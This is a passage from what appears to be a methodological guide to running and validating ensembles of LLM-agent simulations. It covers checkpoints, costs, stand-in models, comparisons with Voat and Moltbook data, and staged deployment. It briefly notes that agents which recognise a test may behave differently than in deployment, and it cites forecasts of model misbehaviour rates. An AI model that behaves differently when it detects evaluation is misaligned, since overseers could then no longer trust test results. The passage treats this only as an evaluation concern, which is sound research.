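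### What to record and what to save

A useful log lets someone reconstruct a run and notice when its conditions changed.

| When | What to record |
|---|---|
| Once per run | Configuration, code version, model and serving software, hardware, seeds, dates, and why the run ended |
| Every model call | Full prompt, sampling settings, raw reply, the action read from it, the model name returned, number of retries, tokens and time taken |
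| Every round | Order of turns, state of the environment, outside data, and messages sent and delivered |

A *checkpoint* contains everything needed to continue the run: the agents' memories, unread messages, the environment, and the current state of every random number generator. The original seed is not enough, because if the software resumed the lake run at round 51 from the seed alone, it would reuse the turn order from round 1. To create a branch, the tester restores everything except the generator states and gives the generators new seeds.

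The safest time to save a checkpoint is at the end of a round, when no agent is waiting for a reply. If the software saves mid-round, it might lose an action or carry it out twice. Saving every ten rounds limits the loss from a crash to 500 model calls, compared with up to 5,000 without checkpoints.

*Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (Liu and Lu, 2026) shows how easily a replay can go wrong, even without new replies from a model. Liu and Lu replayed the recorded code from 71 failed agent runs in AppWorld, a test environment of simulated apps. With the declared settings, 42 replays matched the original output, database changes and test results. Resetting the random number generator before each interaction raised that number to 68. When they compared only the databases and test results, the difference between the two methods shrank from 26 replays to four, with one case unresolved.

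They also found four cases where the stored state differed even though the outputs and test results matched. In a longer run, such a difference could affect a later action, so a tester should test the checkpoints before running the ensemble. With recorded replies, a run that stops and resumes in round 50 should have exactly the same state in round 100 as one that never stopped. The test should compare the whole state, because comparing only the final stock could miss a lost message.

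### Running many populations at once

Separate runs don't need to exchange information, so a tester can run them in parallel. But turns within a run often have to happen in order. If each fishing agent sees the current stock before acting, its prompt isn't ready until the previous agent has finished. At two seconds per call, a run of 5,000 calls then takes 10,000 seconds, or almost three hours.

If all fifty agents instead saw only the stock at the start of the round, the software could request their actions at the same time, and a run could take little more than three minutes. But this would change the experiment, because agents could no longer react to catches made earlier in the same round, and the tester would need a rule for when they try to take more fish than remain. The tester should choose between the two designs based on the situation being studied, not on speed.

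The tester can keep turns in order without leaving a server idle by running many lakes side by side. The servers for the ten social worlds had 32 H100 chips and could process up to 512 calls at once. If each call still took two seconds at full load, servers with that capacity could finish the 9 million calls in about ten hours and the 256 million in about 12 days.

Runs that share servers can affect each other when they should be independent. In the social worlds, agents act when notifications arrive or after 30 minutes without activity. Heavy traffic from one world could delay a reply in another and change which agent speaks first. A simulated clock prevents this because it advances only when the necessary replies have arrived. The software must also keep each run's memories and files separate.

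### Runs that crash

Dropping failed runs can bias the results if failure is related to the outcome. Suppose 35 of 100 lakes collapse, and agents in collapsing lakes write longer messages, which sometimes exceed the model's text limit. The software crashes in 14 of these 35 runs but in only two of the other 65. Of the 84 completed runs, 21 end in collapse, so a tester who drops the failed runs would report a collapse rate of 25% instead of 35%.

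Replacing the crashed runs with new ones until 100 are complete would leave the same bias. It's better to fix the fault and continue from the last checkpoint. If that is impossible, the tester can report the range of possible rates, as for the lost Three Mile Island runs. Here the range is 21% to 37%.

Discarding individual replies can cause the same problem. In Facchini's study, 251 of about 248,400 replies had the wrong format. In one model's run, the malformed replies were concentrated in certain groups of founders and at certain times, so excluding them would have biased the estimate upwards. Facchini instead recovered all 251 with a fixed rule. Asking an agent again until it gives a valid answer also changes which actions enter the simulation, so the log should keep every rejected reply.

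Connection errors are usually safer to retry, because no answer arrived to influence the decision to retry. The software still needs to check whether the original request already caused an action, such as sending a message.

### Software for experiments

Agent-based modellers already have software that schedules runs, varies the inputs and collects the results.

| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| NetLogo BehaviorSpace | Runs a NetLogo model with chosen combinations of inputs and repeats, and saves the results in a table |
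| GAMA batch experiments | Sample inputs, repeat runs and carry out analyses such as Morris and Sobol |
| OpenMOLE | Distributes runs of almost any program across many computers, with built-in sampling and search methods |
| EMEWS | Lets an algorithm written in Python or R choose new runs on a supercomputer as results arrive |

BehaviorSpace is the easiest choice for a simple sweep in NetLogo. *NL4Py* (Gunaratne and Garibay, 2018) describes a package that gives the tester more control. It runs many NetLogo models in parallel from Python, where the tester can calculate Sobol indices with other packages. OpenMOLE and EMEWS are better suited to a population that already exists as a separate program, such as one that calls a language model.

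Automatic reports still need checking. The analysis in GAMA's *Stochastic Analysis* tutorial samples 100 configurations, runs each 25 times, and reports the number of replicates at which the standard error or coefficient of variation stops falling by more than a chosen amount. Like the stopping rules based on small changes, this threshold doesn't show whether the estimate is precise enough. If no number of replicates meets it, the report gives the largest number tested, which a reader could mistake for a recommendation. For the lake, those 2,500 runs would take 12.5 million model calls.

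Platforms for language-model agents tend to emphasise the size of a single population. OASIS supports up to a million agents, and AgentSociety has simulated more than 10,000, with about 5 million interactions. For an ensemble, a million agents would be more informative if they were split into 20,000 separate populations of 50.

The number of agents is also a poor guide to speed, because a platform may activate only a small share of them at each step. To plan an ensemble, a tester needs to know the number of model calls per second, along with the model, hardware and typical length of prompts and replies. The software also has to stay within the provider's request limits, which matter less for the traditional models that these experiment tools were built to run.

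### The bill

Providers usually charge separately for the tokens a model reads and those it writes:

cost = calls × (tokens read × price per token read + tokens written × price per token written).

Suppose an average fishing prompt has 1,500 tokens and the reply has 100. At illustrative prices of $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written, each call costs $0.002 and a run of 5,000 calls costs $10. Prices vary widely and change often, so a tester should use current ones.

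| Type of call | One run | 1,800 runs (9 million calls) | 51,200 runs (256 million calls) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 tokens read, 100 written | $10 | $18,000 | $512,000 |
| Same, with 1,000 of the tokens read at a 90% discount | $5.50 | $9,900 | $281,600 |
| 1,500 tokens read, 1,000 written | $32.50 | $58,500 | $1,664,000 |

The discount in the second row represents *prompt caching*. The server keeps its calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them when another prompt starts with exactly the same text. To benefit, the tester can put the shared rules first, then the persona, and the latest events last. But the order of instructions can affect behaviour, so it should stay the same throughout the ensemble.

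The third row shows the effect of letting agents reason at length before they act, if the provider charges for reasoning as it does for written text. Long memories also raise the cost. If each round added 50 tokens to an agent's history and nothing were removed, the average prompt would grow to about 4,000 tokens, and a run with short replies would cost about $22.50.

Some providers offer discounts for requests that can wait up to a day. These suit independent questions but work badly for a population. One run would last 100 days if every round took a day, or almost 14 years if every turn did.

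Stopping the calls once a lake has collapsed saves money without losing information about the final stock. If 35% of lakes collapse near round 24, the average run takes about 3,670 calls instead of 5,000.

### Cheaper stand-in models

A smaller model can cut the cost much further. At the speed of Thinking Machines Lab's test with Qwen3-8B, one chip would generate 9 million replies of about 100 tokens in 65 hours, or in 105 hours with batch-invariant inference. At an assumed $3 per hour, this would cost about $200 or $315. Long fishing prompts would probably take more time, but the total could still be far below $18,000.

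The smaller model's agents may behave differently. When Alisch and colleagues changed the model but kept the same personas, the average number of lasting partners per agent changed greatly in some cases.

| Model | Worlds | Lasting partners per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B (original) | 10 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 10 | 2.6 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 1 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 | 39 |

Llama 4 Scout looks like a reasonable stand-in on this measure, but the pairs that recurred in the original worlds did not appear in the Llama worlds. A stand-in can therefore be adequate for one outcome and misleading for another. The same caution applies to using a compressed version of the original model or switching off its reasoning.

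Stand-ins are safest for finding software faults, testing checkpoints and estimating how long runs take. They can also suggest which inputs to study, but an input that has no effect on the cheap model's agents may still affect the target model's agents. Before discarding an input, the tester should vary it in some runs with the target model.

It is also possible to combine the two models in one estimate. Suppose the tester wants the average final stock over a wide range of configurations, and makes one run of each of 2,000 configurations with the stand-in. The tester then picks 100 of these at random and runs them with the target model too. The combined estimate is

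*ȳ* + *b* × (*x̄*_all − *x̄*_100),

where *ȳ* is the average of the 100 target runs, *x̄*_all is the stand-in's average over all 2,000 configurations, and *x̄*_100 is its average over the selected 100. The formula corrects for a selection that happened to contain unusually full or empty lakes. If *b* is fixed in advance, the estimate is unbiased even if the stand-in always predicts too much fish.

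The gain depends on *ρ*, the correlation between the two models' outcomes over the same configurations. With the best value of *b*, the variance is approximately

(*s*²/100) × [1 − *ρ*² × (1 − 100/2,000)],

where *s* is the standard deviation of the target runs. If a target run costs $10 and a stand-in run costs $0.50, the whole design costs $2,000, which could otherwise pay for 200 target runs. With a correlation of 0.8, the combined estimate is as precise as 255 target runs. With a correlation of 0.3, it is only as precise as 109, so the tester would have done better without the stand-in. The break-even point is a correlation of about 0.73, which the tester can check with a small pilot of both models before paying for the rest.

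## What an ensemble can say about real agent populations

An ensemble can estimate a simulation's behavior very precisely, but the estimate may still be wrong for the agents that a company deploys. The error has three sources: runs of the same configuration vary by chance, another equally reasonable configuration would have given a different average, and the simulation differs from the real system. Adding replicates reduces only the error from chance variation.

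Suppose again that the lake's average final stock has a standard deviation of 150 units between prompt wordings and 250 units between runs. Suppose also that real lakes end with 100 units less than simulated ones, averaged over all reasonable wordings. If the tester makes *n* runs with one wording, the typical error is

√(100² + 150² + 250²/*n*).

This is 182 units after 100 runs. Splitting the runs among 100 wordings lowers it to 104, but the 100 units of mismatch would remain after any number of simulated runs. An audit such as TRAILS, from Ye and colleagues, can measure how much the configuration matters, but measuring the mismatch requires data from the real system.

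### Thirty simulated forums and thirty months of Voat

In *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues compared 30 runs of a simulated forum with 30 separate 30-day windows from the technology section of Voat, a defunct news site similar to Reddit.

Each run started with 50 agents and lasted 30 simulated days. The software added and removed agents every day. The agents had personas but no memories. At each turn, an agent could do nothing or take one of two randomly drawn actions, such as commenting or sharing a link that Voat users had posted. The team used ten other time windows of Voat data to set the population's growth and the agents' activity.

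The table compares averages over the runs and the windows. Toxicity is the probability, according to a classifier, that a text is toxic.

| Measure | Simulation | Voat | Do the 99% intervals overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique users | 610 | 591 | Yes |
| Opening posts | 593 | 569 | Yes |
| Daily active users | 37.3 | 32.7 | Yes |
| Users in the largest connected group | 406 | 414 | Yes |
| Comments | 904 | 733 | No |
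| Average thread length | 2.53 | 2.25 | No |
| Toxicity of all texts | 0.143 | 0.119 | No |
| Toxicity of opening posts | 0.116 | 0.031 | No |
| Toxicity of comments | 0.161 | 0.189 | No |
| Share of the largest group that forms a dense core | 19.6% | 5.1% | No |
| Pairs of users in contact more than once | 5.9% | 8.7% | No |

The matches on users and posts are weaker evidence than they seem, because the team had tuned the simulation to Voat's size and activity. Intervals also overlap more easily when the data are imprecise. For opening posts, a 99% interval for the difference runs from about 50 fewer in the simulation to 100 more. For daily active users, the two intervals barely overlap, and a standard test of the difference gives *p* ≈ 0.016. Tomašević and colleagues therefore describe the overlaps as agreement on a coarse scale.

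The overall toxicity score hides two errors in opposite directions. Simulated opening posts were 3.8 times as toxic as real ones, while simulated comments were 15% less toxic than real ones.

The team also compared how posts and contacts were distributed among users. They tested each run and each window for a *power law*, a distribution in which a few users have far more contacts than everyone else. They fitted the law to the users above a cut-off and generated 1,000 artificial samples from the fit. A run or window passed if it had enough users above the cut-off and if at least 10% of the artificial samples deviated from the law as much as the data did. For contacts, 28 of the 30 Voat windows passed, but only five of the 30 runs did.

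For posts per user, the result was reversed, with 27 runs and only nine windows passing. But the most active 1% of users wrote 30.4% of the posts in a typical Voat window and only 5.1% in a typical run. These shares are more informative than the type of curve. The simulation probably lacked very active users because no agent could take more than ten actions per activation.

The number of opening posts also varied much more between months on Voat, with a standard deviation of 146, than between runs of the simulation, with a standard deviation of 32. Predicting a month's posts from the runs, allowing two standard deviations either way, would have given a range of 529 to 658. If the monthly counts on Voat follow a bell curve, only about a third of them would fall in that range.

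In the simulation, 99.6% of topics resembled a topic on Voat, partly because the agents were set up to share Voat links and have technology interests. The check also doesn't measure how many of Voat's topics the simulation covered. A run had about 24 topics and the Voat sample had 140, so every topic in a run could have a match even if the run left out most of what Voat users discussed.

Finally, the team changed one setting at a time in shorter, ten-day runs. Making comments much more likely relative to posts raised the number of comments per day by 128%, and giving agents neutral personas lowered toxicity by 47%. In the main runs, the standard deviation of the number of comments was only 5% of the average, so the choice of settings can affect results far more than chance. The exact percentages may not hold for the main runs, because the ten-day baseline was about three times as toxic.

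### A real population has only one history

Voat's 30 windows are not 30 independent forums. The same users, rules and news stories can affect several months in a row, so neighbouring windows may resemble each other. If each window has a correlation of *r* with the next, and the correlation fades steadily with distance, *n* windows contain about as much information as

*n* × (1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, which is an assumption and not a measured value, the 30 windows would be worth only ten. The 99% interval for Voat's comments would then widen from 601–865 to about 463–1,003, which includes the simulation's 904. The mismatch in comments would no longer be clear, and the matches on users and posts would mean even less.

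Time windows from one history can replace separate runs only if the process is ergodic, meaning that averages over one long run match averages across many runs. A forum that has driven away its moderate users may never return to its earlier state, and data from its later months can't show what would have happened if those users had stayed.

A tester with only one real outcome can instead check where it falls among the simulated ones. If the real outcome came from the same distribution as 30 simulated ones, it would be the highest or lowest of the 31 about 6.5% of the time. That chance falls to 5% with 39 runs, so the tester needs at least that many before an extreme real value can count as a mismatch at the 5% level.

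Even this check can't confirm a probability from one real outcome. If 35% of simulated lakes collapse, a real lake is consistent with the simulation whether it collapses or survives. Probabilities are easier to check for AI agents than for human societies, because a company can install the same team of agents at fifty customers. If those teams don't interact, they provide fifty real histories to compare with the simulation.

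### Matching the average but not the variety

Many studies compare only averages with real data. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 simulation studies from leading AI venues and other highly cited work. Fourteen compared their results with data or published findings on people. All 14 checked an average, but only nine checked the variance, and seven of those nine found less variety among the simulated people than among real ones. The sample is small and not random, so these proportions may not hold for the whole field.

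Wu and colleagues attribute the lack of variety to language models' tendency to act as an "average persona". In one experiment, participants had to guess two thirds of the average guess. GPT-4 favoured the same numbers as people, such as 33 and 50, but chose other numbers much less often.

Differences between agents can determine how a population behaves. Suppose each of the fifty fishing agents starts to overfish once it sees a certain number of others doing so. If these thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 49, the agent with a threshold of 0 starts, the agent with a threshold of 1 follows, and eventually all fifty overfish. If every agent has the average threshold of 24.5, none of them starts. Nine of the reviewed studies were about questions that depend heavily on such differences, but only four of those included checks of both the average and the variance.

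*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) sets out six conditions for simulations used to support claims about people and reports how often 576 studies from 350 papers met them. The percentages exclude studies that gave too little information to judge.

| Principle | What it requires | Studies that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents have varied backgrounds | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to what other agents do | 92.6% |
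| Memory | Agents keep and update information over time | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | Prompts don't push agents towards the expected result | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | Models can't work out the experiment's purpose from the prompt | 37.7% |
| Realism | The comparison uses data on people, not just a theory | 36.1% |

Only 14 studies met all six. The figure for minimal control is rough because it comes from language-model judgements, which matched those of human reviewers only moderately on a small sample.

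The researchers also repeated five published experiments with designs that followed the principles. One original prompt told agents to show confirmation bias when they read fake news. Without that line, the share of agents that believed the news fell from 56% to 33%. In another experiment, the original agents were told who was friends with whom, and 61% of groups of three settled into the pattern that a well-known theory predicts. When agents had to infer friendships from conversation, 34% of groups did. But in a simulation of a growing social network, the new design still produced a few agents with very many friends. Design choices can therefore create or inflate a result, but they don't explain every pattern in these simulations.

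### When the agents are the subject

*The PIMMUR Principles* makes clear that its principles don't apply to studies of how a group of machines behaves. If a company plans to deploy fifty copies of one model, then fifty identical agents are an accurate test population, because the real system will lack human variety too. If the deployed agents will have instructions to maximise profit, the test agents need the same instructions. Likewise, the agents in Emergence World don't have to resemble townspeople for the runs to show how those models behave under those rules.

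Unawareness still matters because an agent that recognises a test may behave differently in it than in deployment. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) warns that better realism scores may reflect more polished language instead of more realistic behaviour.

An ensemble can differ from the real population in its models, prompts, tools, permissions and users. Simulated users are a known weak point. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 language models playing users with 451 real people. The simulated users made the agents' tasks too easy, which inflated success rates, and they gave uniformly positive feedback, whereas the real people also expressed dissatisfaction. In an experiment in *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), the choice of simulated user changed an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. The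 simulations underestimated success on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones, so no single correction would fix both errors.

Real data can reduce this problem. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports forecasts of how often GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 would misbehave after release, made by running each model on a sample of real conversations. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts were more accurate than the previous model's rate in 8 of 11 cases. For smaller changes, they were more accurate in only 3 of 9. The method therefore seems better at warning of large changes than at predicting exact rates.

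Those forecasts were for single models. A population is harder to test this way because recorded conversations contain the old agents' messages. New agents that only continue these conversations have little chance to influence one another from the start, so the tester would still need complete runs.

### Unpredictability as a goal

Chen, Badshah and colleagues (2025), in *Static Sandboxes Are Inadequate*, argue that fixed scenarios and outcome measures are the wrong approach, and that researchers should embrace unpredictability rather than try to control it. They want simulations in which agents and their environment keep changing each other, and agents can invent new tasks, roles and rules. They would judge such a simulation partly by the unexpected behaviour it produces.

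The criticism of fixed tests is fair. If the lake simulation allows only fishing and messages, no number of runs can show whether agents would sell fishing rights or set up a police force if they could. Real agents may also get new tools, and their users may give them tasks that nobody planned for.

However, testers still need repeated runs when agents have more freedom. If agents invent a market in one open-ended run, the tester has to find out how often that happens. The frequency of markets across runs can be quite stable even when the course of each run is unpredictable. New behaviour in a simulation may also result from quirks of its prompts or tools, which would make it poor evidence about deployed agents. Chen and colleagues themselves call for better ways to evaluate emergent behaviour and for continuous safety monitoring.

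The two approaches work well in sequence. A tester can use open-ended runs to discover behaviours, define the important ones precisely, and then count them in fresh replicates, as they would for anything found by a search.

### From simulation to limited deployment

Because no simulation captures everything, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, recommend testing in stages. Their report for the Gradient Institute covers organisations that control all the agents involved. It describes four stages:

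1. **Simulation.** Agents face simplified problems that give early clues about how they interact.
2. **Sandbox.** Agents work under realistic constraints, but in isolation from the real world.
3. **Pilot.** A small real deployment has extra safety controls and more human oversight.
4. **Monitored deployment.** The organisation watches for known failures and gives people a way to report new ones.

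If the results of one stage contradict those of an earlier one, the organisation should find out why before it continues. A pilot can still give false reassurance, because its human supervisors may fix coordination problems that would persist in a larger deployment with less oversight. A pilot with one population also provides only one observation.

Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor to allow for the gap between simulation and reality. This encourages caution, but the factor is chosen by judgement rather than measured. A factor of 3 would also turn a 40% failure rate into an impossible 120%, and would leave a rate of zero unchanged. After 30 runs without a failure, a tester should instead start from the upper confidence limit of 9.5%, which the same factor raises to about 29%.

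*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank uses simulation to screen its customer service agents early. A batch of 100 simulated conversations took less than ten minutes and exposed failed tool calls before customers saw them. The test agents used the real descriptions of the bank's tools, but tools that could change an account returned artificial answers. The bank still bases its deployment decisions on results with real customers.

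Public evidence about large populations of deployed agents comes mainly from Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) reports many of the statistical patterns of human communities among about 185,000 active agents. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) also reports that the network's overall scaling resembles that of human networks, but its internal organisation differs markedly. The simulated Voat showed a similar mismatch, with about the right number of users but the wrong pattern of contacts. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests that much of the activity may look like conversation but lack sustained exchange.

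It is unclear whether agents wrote all the posts on Moltbook. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes all participants as agents, but *Let There Be Claws* (2026) warns that checks on whether a person or an agent ran an account were weak or absent. Researchers also have only one history of Moltbook. To test an ensemble against it, they would have to simulate the forum many times with similar models and tools, preferably before looking at the outcomes they want to predict.

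### What a report should contain

Readers can judge an ensemble only if they know what the testers ran. ODD, a widely used standard for describing agent-based models, has no place for details such as how software builds a prompt. Downes and colleagues propose extending it with five blocks, which cover the agent's architecture, its identity, the models and their settings, each type of model call, and validation. The validation block includes the number of replicates and the unit over which the researchers measured variation.

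None of the 28 papers the team reviewed fully specified its main model call. An outsider would have had to guess at least some of the details of building prompts and reading replies in 77% of cases. One person did all the scoring, and the team has not yet tested whether the new standard helps others rebuild a simulation.

An ensemble needs some further information about how the testers chose, counted and compared the runs. The table gives invented entries for the lake.

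| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim and target | How often the lake will collapse when a company deploys these fifty agents |
| Main outcome, and when the testers chose it | Collapse within 100 rounds, chosen before the first run |
| Configuration | All prompts, settings, code and model versions, with the rules for reading and retrying replies |
| Runs and unit of analysis | 100 runs, each counted as one observation |
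| What varied between runs | Turn order, network and the model's sampling |
| Lost runs and unreadable replies | Four crashed runs, all resumed from checkpoints, and 0.4% of replies |
| Result with its spread | 35 collapses (95% interval 26% to 45%), and 780 to 880 units in the surviving lakes |
| Sensitivity to the configuration | Collapse rates from 22% to 51% across ten prompt wordings |
| How the testers chose configurations | Standard settings for the main result, with runs from a search reported separately |
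| Known differences from the real system | No bad weather, and 100 rounds instead of a year |
| Comparison with real data | Three pilot lakes, one of which collapsed |

The testers should also publish the outcome of every run, so that readers can look for separate endings and recalculate the intervals. In this example, the three pilots barely test the simulation. One of them collapsed, which is close to the simulated rate of 35%, but with so few pilots the true collapse rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 91%.
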